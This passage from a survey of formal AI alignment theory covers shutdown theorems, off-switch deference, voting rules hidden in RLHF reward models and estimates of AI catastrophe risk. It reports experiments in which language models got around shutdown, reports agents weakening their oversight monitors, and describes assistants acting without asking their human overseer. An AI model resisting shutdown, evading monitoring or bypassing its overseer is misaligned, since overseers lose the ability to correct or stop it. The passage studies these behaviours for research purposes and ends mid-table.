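| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. The average result is −1 on version 1.0, so the human refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the human agrees. This policy has an expected value of 1. The assistant does better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code, which yields 3, −1, 0 and 5 in the four cases, an average of 1.75. An assistant whose only goal is the human's therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

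The assistant could solve this problem by telling the human which type of code it has. The human can then approve only the two good combinations, which raises the average payoff to 2, and the assistant can always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that this works whenever the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. Partial remedies can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the human sees only the first digit. If the human sees the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33, but the human decides only half as often. Letting the assistant send a message too short to convey everything it knows can also reduce deference.

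Garber and colleagues argue that this is a concern even though the human's payoff goes up each time, because the payoff in a formula may leave out part of what the human cares about. For example, the table omits the preference of someone who would accept a few undeleted files to keep control of the computer. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Why ordinary preferences make the button matter

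All these robots try to serve the human. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, drops that assumption because training might give a machine other goals. The problem is then to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that suggest these requirements conflict.

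The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what would happen after a press. The main condition is that the agent chooses whatever gives it a better chance of getting what it prefers. It must also have transitive preferences, think at least one step ahead, and not object to tampering with the button as such.

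This theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that such agents would be rare. It assumes completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent can have a short life or a long one, discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, and prefers more facts when the lives are the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to the short life. So for each short life, there is at most one long life that the agent values equally. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life, the agent has a preference in at least 30, and in each of those it has a reason to influence the button.

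The third theorem shows that an agent with even a little patience will, in some cases, accept a worse result now to control the button later, and that a more patient agent will accept a greater loss. The time and resources that tampering usually takes will therefore not always deter it. Patience is hard to give up, because a machine without it could not carry out any plan whose benefits come later.

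### Incomplete preferences

Thornley uses the theorems as a checklist, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. He proposes dropping completeness. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the law career pays an extra £100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made them prefer law. Decision theorists call a lack of preference that persists after such an improvement a preferential gap.

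In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have such a gap between any two lives of different lengths, while still preferring better results to worse ones within each length. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". Offered a choice of lengths, the agent picks one at random and then does as well as it can in the time it has. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent will never accept worse results merely to change how likely it is to shut down early or late.

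*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which reports training experiments updated in October 2026, includes a test of this property. A language model must summarise a legal case, with a 65 per cent chance of being shut down early. Its summary will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, an expected score of 5.1. The model can spend time writing a script that cuts the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but the scores then fall to 1 and 7. The expected score rises to 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected score writes the script. An agent of Thornley's kind does not, because the script lowers its score by 2 points whether shutdown comes early or late.

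### Training agents not to mind

The training method discourages an agent from choosing the same length again and again. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* first tried it on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid, and Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and language models. The agent faces the same situation many times without remembering its earlier choices. On run number i, its reward is:

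λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c / m

Here c is the value of the coins the agent collects, m is the most it could have collected in a life of that length, k is the number of lengths available, and a is the number of times it has already chosen this length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9. With two lengths, an agent that chose the long life on its first two runs has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long life again and by 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot alternate between the two lengths, and its best policy is to choose at random.

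In unfamiliar grids, agents trained this way collected about 74 per cent of the coins available for the run length they chose, compared with 64 to 67 per cent for conventionally trained agents. They also varied how long they ran, which the conventional agents never did.

The results for language models are more mixed. The team found that the order of the answer options partly explained its earlier figures, so it repeated the experiments on four models with the options shuffled. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* measures randomness on a scale where 1 is an even split between two lengths. The trained models scored 0.65 to 0.88, roughly splits of 83–17 to 70–30, while conventionally trained ones scored below 0.06. In tests like the legal summary, the share of answers in which the model gave something up to influence shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than under conventional training. This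 is progress, but Thornley's theorem concerns an agent that *never* makes such a sacrifice.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that the method makes agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life, or press a button that extends its life and collect 100. The ideal agent under this training presses the button half the time and averages 50.5 coins. It still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares its coins only with the most it could have collected in the lifespan it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss may be small where the agent has little control over its lifespan, as in the legal summary, where refusing to write the script loses only 0.4 points. It would be large for a research agent that could finish an experiment by asking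 for another day.

Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem describes the dangerous case. A dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when its owner says so, because the command changes what it wants. A machine that prefers to keep running may likewise prefer to stop once people urgently ask it to, either because it cares about their wishes or because it takes the request as evidence that continuing would do harm. Thornley's theorem does not rule this out, so it does not show by itself that machines will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. But a machine that takes the request as evidence reasons like the robot in the off-switch game, and Carey's sign error would make it fail too. Thorstad's reply assumes that the machine's values are roughly right, and Thornley wants a safeguard that does not depend on that.

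### What the models predict about language models

A trained language model has no utility function that an engineer can read, and people's preferences may not be a good guide to their values. Cullen and colleagues avoid the first problem by defining preference as reliable choice. The effect of answer order shows the limits of this definition, since a model that picks an option because it is listed first is not making a choice about shutdown.

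Experiments with language models don't fully fit either theory. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Instructing them to allow it reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance vanished in the three models they tested once the instructions explained how to comply. It also vanished when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to survive should have resisted replacement more, so confusion about which instruction took priority better explains most of these results.

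These models are more than a year old, and the task was harmless. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them. These cases show that agents sometimes interfere with oversight, but the theorems cannot explain why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions, including the written codes that require a model to accept shutdown, help if the agent misunderstood, but not if it has a goal that conflicts with them.

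Some theorists have tried to predict how a machine will behave by counting the goals it might have. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. For each one that favours shutdown in a new situation, they could construct others that oppose it by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state. Thorstad replies that training does not pick goals at random. A model that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even though a reward function that permits it would fit the data equally well. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects similarly to related theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that agent will behave.

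Idealised models are much better at refuting general claims. The off-switch game refutes the claim that any rational machine with a goal must resist being switched off, because it gives a consistent example of one that does not. A single such example is enough, however unrealistic. Garber and colleagues' file-deletion case likewise refutes the claim that a machine with the right goals will always defer to a rational person. Neither example shows how common such machines will be.

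Researchers can also use the models to decide which assumption to test. In the off-switch game, deference depends on the machine estimating that the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Researchers could check whether a language model behaves this way by telling it how often its supervisor makes mistakes and varying the evidence that an action is safe. If it stops deferring once the supervisor seems less reliable than its own judgement, then making it more accurate, or merely more confident, will make it harder to stop. If it keeps deferring however high the supervisor's stated error rate, its obedience comes from something other than the game's reasoning, and researchers would need to find out what could make it stop obeying.

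## Combining many people's judgements in training language models

The off-switch game has one human, who knows what they want. A company that trains a chatbot collects judgements from many people, who often disagree about which answer is better. The usual training method gives each answer a single score, so it has to settle these disagreements somehow. It does so by a voting rule that the developers may never have considered, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls "the hidden ballot in the loss function". (A loss function is the measure of error that training minimises.)

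### From comparisons to scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers a and b have scores r(a) and r(b), then:

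Pr(a person prefers a to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even split, a lead of 1 means that 73 per cent prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 3 means 95 per cent.

The formula assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that it treats disagreement as random error in how people judge quality on that scale. This is reasonable when people are judging whether a piece of code works, but if the question is whether a chatbot should joke about religion, a 60–40 split probably means that two groups want different things.

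### The hidden Borda count

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, and a majority prefers A to C. The Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. The average points per person are:

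| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 60 per cent | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| From the 40 per cent | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

B wins, and fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the same people's comparisons gives it a score of about 1.5, compared with 1.2 for A and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, but only 40 per cent do.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting scores to pooled comparisons produces the Borda ranking under certain conditions. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate against the other answers equals its actual one, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by their actual win rates, as the Borda count does. Halpern and colleagues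 trace the key equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random. It also assumes that the reward model can assign any score to any answer, with a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit exists. Real training only approximates these conditions, and some common practices change the rule. For example, developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests and B wins one, so A ranks first under this rule.

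There is a case for B as the winner, since nobody ranks it last, while 40 per cent rank A last. The Borda count favours answers that are widely acceptable, which its critics say rewards blandness. Training can also make the model give a narrow winner almost every time. In the idealised theory, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by e^(β × score), where β is the strength of training. If the three answers were equally likely at first, the model gives B 51 per cent of the time and A 38 per cent when β = 1, and B more than 95 per cent of the time when β = 10.

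The winner also depends on which answers the developers sampled. B beats A only if C and its paraphrases make up more than a fifth of the sample, because B gains its advantage from comparisons with C. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this share may have little to do with anyone's preferences. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved that giving less weight to answers with many near-copies solves this problem, but someone must first define how similar two answers are.

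People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If more than a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins. Paid annotators may not care enough to do this, but campaigners who send feedback through a public chatbot might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which adopts the first choice of one randomly chosen person and would here select A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. This rule ignores second choices, so it cannot find a compromise.

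### How much people care

When someone compares two answers, their choice shows which one they prefer but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university applications. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, American aid for low-income students, so training on users' comparisons leads the chatbot to omit this information. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading it and 20 per cent gain 20. Including it would raise average utility by 3.2 units, but most users would prefer the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

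Pooling judgements made on different criteria causes similar trouble. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this dataset, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of these prompts, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained on the harmlessness judgements and 25 per cent for the model trained on both. They then trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each answer and ranked answers by the bottom of the range. This reduced the failures to 13 per cent and lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness by only two points.

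Asking each person for a second comparison also helps. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent public looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to work out what kinds of voters there are and how many of each.

### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whichever answer is chosen, a majority prefers another.

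The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking is complete and has no cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B.
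- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, explain that the usual way out is to weaken the fourth condition. The Borda count violates it, since removing C from the 60–40 example reverses the order of A and B. Many rules remain, and they can disagree completely. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people vote:

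| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

The Borda count elects C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's over B, and elects B.

The theorem's first condition fits the training of a general chatbot, which must answer questions on which people could have almost any views. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under general preferences, the probability of a majority cycle approaches one as the number of annotators grows. Cycles should be rarer where people broadly agree. The theorem's restriction to rankings also fits current practice, but developers could ask people how strong their preferences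 are as well.

Of these conditions, the complete ranking fits language models worst, because a chatbot can vary its answers, even though a reward model has to rank them. A maximal lottery is a mix of answers that does at least as well as any other mix in majority comparisons. In the three-group cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a mix by having it compete against versions of itself. Varying the answer suits a request for a poem better than a medical question, where users need the same correct advice every time. In the 60–40 example, a maximal lottery selects A every time because A beats both other answers, so it does nothing for the 40 per cent who rank A last.

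Nash learning has a provable advantage over RLHF. Paul Gölz and colleagues (2025) studied how far average utility can fall below the best possible when people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In this formula, η measures how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. When η is large, people choose almost as consistently when little is at stake as when a lot is, so their choices reveal less about how much they care. The best possible average utility can then be about η times what RLHF achieves, or more. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and Nash learning guarantees about η/2. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that users would notice a difference.

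### When a unanimous preference loses

The Borda count satisfies unanimity, which seems the safest of Arrow's conditions, but a reward model may not. Reward models score answers by their features, so they can also score answers nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a model that adds up weighted features can violate unanimity under any of the usual loss functions.

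In a small example, three-quarters of people like long answers and one-quarter like short ones. All of them like accuracy, but they care twice as much about length.

| Answer | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.01 |

Everyone prefers answer 4 to answer 3, and people split 75–25 on every other pair. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula gives length a weight of about 0.8 and accuracy a weight of about −0.2, so answer 3 scores higher than answer 4.

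The formula represents a 75–25 split as a gap of 1.1 between two answers' scores. The gaps between answers 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 cannot all be 1.1, because the third gap is the sum of the first two. The best compromise makes the gap between answers 1 and 2 the smallest, because fewer comparisons depend on it, and the model can do that only by giving more accurate answers lower scores, other things being equal. Answers 3 and 4 are so similar that the unanimous preference between them barely affects the fit.

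Getting that pair wrong does little harm, but the negative weight on accuracy also applies to new answers. The model would score a long answer with accuracy 0 above an equally long one with accuracy 1. A single comparison between two such answers would correct the weight, so the theorem mainly shows the risk of gaps in the data. It does not show how often real reward models fail in this way.

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that always respects unanimity and matches the majority on every pair whenever a weighted sum of features can do so. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work found the same failure in more flexible reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, from October 2026, presents a practical algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than the standard method on both real and synthetic data. The algorithm still uses weighted sums, and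 extending it to other kinds of reward model remains an open problem.

### Impossible objectives and uncertain machines

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI and draws on a different set of results. These come from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, can be illustrated with four worlds:

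1. In World 1, a large population has an excellent life, at a welfare level of 100.
2. In World 2, the same people are at 101 and a huge number of extra people are at 1. This is no worse than World 1, since everyone gained and the extra lives are worth living.
3. In World 3, the same number of people as in World 2 are all at 2. If there are enough extra people, this is no worse than World 2, because it is equal and most people gain.
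4. In World 4, the same number are all at 3. This is better than World 3.

World 4 is therefore better than World 1. But many people believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living, however large. If World 1 is such a population with excellent lives, the two judgements contradict each other.

Eckersley proposes making the machine's objective uncertain in one of two ways. The machine can leave some comparisons undecided, but it must leave at least two of the four open, because deciding any three settles the fourth. Alternatively, it can assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one judgement has at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated. Eckersley concludes that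 machines making high-stakes decisions should not have objective functions in the strict sense and should sometimes be unsure what is best.

The theorem alone does not support that conclusion, because a designer could respond to the lack of a complete ranking that fits all four judgements by rejecting one of them. Some philosophers accept that a vast population of barely good lives can be better than a smaller, happier one. Eckersley replies that building in any such answer would be irresponsible while people disagree so much. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it is a separate argument from the theorem.

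A machine that assigns probabilities to rankings can still have a utility function. If it also has utilities for the outcomes under each ranking, it can calculate the expected utility of every act and rank all the acts. The robot in the off-switch game did this when it was unsure what the human wanted. The machine avoids a complete ranking only if it leaves some comparisons undecided, which resemble the preferential gaps in Thornley's shutdown proposal, but then it has no basis for choosing between those options. A hospital system that cannot rank two budgets, for example, must still spend the money. Eckersley suggests asking a person, choosing at random or doing nothing, among other options, and admits that none is ideal.

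The theorem also applies only to choices that affect how many people exist, which few AI systems make. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom and knowledge, and cites the fairness theorems about risk scores as examples, but each conflict needs its own proof.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines with uncertain objectives will leave other agents' power alone unless those agents threaten a wide range of goals. Carey's faulty robot is a reason to doubt this, since it was uncertain about its objective but still ignored the human.

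### Preferences, values and negotiated norms

One formal argument for combining preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose everyone maximises expected utility and agrees on the probabilities, and an AI system also maximises expected utility and prefers whatever everyone prefers. Harsanyi proved that the system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

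The theorem does not determine the weights. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) give everyone equal weight in their formula for alignment and acknowledge that a different method of combining preferences could change the result.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences are the right thing to combine. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking leaves the reasons out. Someone may pick an answer because it is honest or because it is flattering, and we can't tell what they would want in a new case without knowing which. Some values can't be measured on a common scale, so people sometimes neither prefer one option to another nor consider them equal. Preferences also change, and people can adapt them to oppressive conditions.

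Developers often ask annotators to judge answers against a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than to report what they want. If most annotators fail to notice a form of discrimination, their majority verdict that an answer is harmless is weak evidence that it is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms for its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant would help its user without harming others, and would not pretend to know which career is best for the user. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road. The researchers expect people to agree on such norms more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes.

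That is plausible for broad norms, but people disagree again when they apply them. People who agree that an assistant should not harm others may disagree about whether a joke about religion does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms people *would* agree on, or letting groups run separate systems where this does little harm to outsiders. Separate systems work well for religious jokes, but not for a chatbot that helps people find targets for harassment, because the targets may be outsiders. Relying on hypothetical agreement gives a lot of power to whoever predicts it. If actual negotiators remain divided, they will probably vote and will then need a voting rule.

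Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also concede that formal theories of normative reasoning may be needed. They argue that without such a theory, the only general way to check a machine's moral reasoning is to compare it with human judgements, which are often wrong. They list deontic logic among the candidates, along with logics of preference and of argument. Their evidence that language models reason unreliably is dated, but even a capable model's reasoning needs a standard to be checked against. Deontic logic is not yet a dependable standard, because it has trouble with broken promises.

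### What must be settled before anyone votes

A voting rule needs lists of voters and options, and a decision about which preferences to count. Conitzer and colleagues report that developers have recruited annotators through services such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled judgements of unrepresentative contractors does not reflect society's preferences. Methods for choosing citizens' assemblies could produce a better sample, but someone must first decide which population to sample. If a chatbot's answers affect people who never use it, even a representative sample of its users would exclude those people.

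Public input into written rules raises the same issues. Anthropic's researchers wrote an early set of principles for training a chatbot in what they called a "fairly ad-hoc way". In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting rules. Conitzer and colleagues point to this experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, as more principled than the earlier approach.

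The organisers had to make several choices that the participants could not make by voting. They invited only Americans and asked for general rules rather than judgements of particular answers. They removed some proposals, including hateful ones, and selected rules with support across groups that otherwise disagreed. This produced rules that most participants could accept but left out proposals that divided them. A chatbot must still respond when a user raises one of those divisive subjects, so the rest of its training determines what it says.

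Excluding hateful proposals is easy to defend, but other exclusions are harder to justify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto over a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it. For judgements about harmful content, they suggest giving more weight to the people it would harm, who may also understand the harm better. Both suggestions treat some people's preferences as more important than others', so each needs a moral argument. The Borda count, instant runoff and Nash learning aggregate any votes they are given, including votes to harass someone.

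## Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to estimate its probability from argument and judgement, and their estimates can differ by a factor of more than a million.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the risk of an AI catastrophe into six premises about the years up to 2070. The worry is that capable machines with faulty objectives would seek power because power helps with almost any objective, just as a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

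| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that make plans, understand power, and beat the best humans at tasks such as research or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
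| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe, in this sense, drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. It need not kill anyone.

Carlsmith gives reasons for and against most premises. He supports the third by noting that developers select systems by how they behave in training and do not directly control their objectives, but he also expects testing to expose many faults before deployment. Against the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and very far from the end of human control, but he also argues that a world that had let things go that far would be in serious trouble. In May 2022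 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

The product is very sensitive to moderate changes that all go the same way. Raising the fifth premise from 40 to 50 per cent only lifts the total to 6.4 per cent, but shifting the first five premises together has a much larger effect:

| Change to each of the first five premises | Product |
|---|---|
| 20 points lower | 0.5% |
| 10 points lower | 1.8% |
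| None | 5.1% |
| 10 points higher | 12% |
| 20 points higher | 25% |

Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave overall probabilities from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the report. In the twelve reviews with published estimates, the overall probability ranged from 0.00002 per cent (David Thorstad, the critic of Thornley's shutdown theorems) to more than 77 per cent (Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher). Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1 per cent and the fifth 0.5 per cent. Those two estimates alone lower his overall probability by a factor of 32,000 relative to Carlsmith's.

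Splitting the question up is useful mainly because it reveals such differences. The next table compares Carlsmith's estimates with those of two other reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel, and with the median answers given in May 2023 by a group of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Garfinkel | Superforecasters |
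|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 25% | 30% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 40% | 15% | 58% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 65% | 50% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith on three premises, and moderate differences on the other three were enough to make Aschenbrenner's total a tenth of Carlsmith's. Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel reached nearly the same total for different reasons. If researchers proved the third premise, Aschenbrenner's total would rise to 1.3 per cent and Garfinkel's to 2.7 per cent.

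The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which together come to 42 per cent for them and 21 per cent for Carlsmith. Their last three premises multiply to 0.5 per cent, compared with Carlsmith's 25. The dispute between them is therefore about whether people would contain dangerous systems, and more evidence that safe ones are hard to build would do little to settle it. (Their median answer for the whole argument was 1 per cent, since the median of a group's products need not equal the product of its medians.)

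### Can a chain of premises be trusted?

Long chains of premises may push estimates down, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If six premises each deserve 95 per cent, their product is 74 per cent, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each one 80 per cent gets 26 per cent. Carlsmith tested for this by restating the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The test is weak because Carlsmith had tried to keep the two sets of figures consistent. Soares gave essentially the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 per cent, so the number of premises explains little of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith.

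The choice between multiplying probabilities and estimating the total directly may matter more for some people than for others. The probabilities that one reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave for the premises multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that the survey asked superforecasters whether the product of their probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given directly. This is a good check because direct estimates have the opposite weakness to multiplied ones, in that people easily forget how many things have to go wrong.

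Conditional probabilities are also easy to misjudge. Suppose institutions are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If they are competent, premise 4 has a probability of 30 per cent and premise 5, given premise 4, has a probability of 10 per cent. If they are incompetent, these probabilities are 90 and 70 per cent. Averaging each premise separately gives 60 and 40 per cent, with a product of 24 per cent. The correct product is 33 per cent, because trillion-dollar damage is evidence that institutions are incompetent, which raises the probability of premise 5 to 55 per cent. A forecaster who imagines today's institutions when judging premise 5 will leave out this adjustment.

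The chain also leaves out some routes to catastrophe. A developer might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or less capable systems might seek power. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for these, and calls the product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. It is a lower bound only if the six inputs are right. The estimate does not cover the risk of people using obedient AI to seize power.

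### Confidence is not a failure rate

The estimate that an American has a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a car accident each year came from counting deaths. Anyone can repeat the count, and more years of data make it more reliable. Carlsmith's 5 per cent expresses how confident one person is after weighing the arguments. The reactor study at least had failure records for pumps and valves, but no comparable records exist for Carlsmith's premises.

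Forecasters can earn trust if, over many questions, events happen about as often as they predicted, but an existential catastrophe can happen only once. If humanity reaches 2070 safely, that outcome will favour a forecaster who gave a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over one who gave 20 per cent by a ratio of only 1.25 to 1.

Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3. But the three sides you haven't seen could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Lohn calls the lower bound the *belief* that a star will come up and the upper bound its *plausibility*.

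Lohn proposes that experts divide their judgement into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. A probability of 25 per cent could then mean either 0.25, 0.75 and 0 or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, since in both cases the first number is a quarter of the first two combined. The split shows whether an expert claims to know a lot or almost nothing, which a minister would want to know before deciding whether to pay for more research. But the minister must also decide what to do in the meantime, and a belief of 0.001 with a plausibility of 0.997 is little help with that. The three numbers are also no less subjective than the single probability they replace.

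### Eight weeks of discussion between sceptics and the concerned

If the disagreement came from ignorance of the other side's arguments, discussion should reduce it. Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues tested this at the Forecasting Research Institute (*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, 2024). In a large tournament the institute had run in 2022, the median superforecaster gave human extinction from any cause by 2100 a 1 per cent chance, and the median expert gave it 6 per cent (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*).

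For the follow-up, the researchers recruited 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, forecast and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

| Median probability of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
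|---|---|---|
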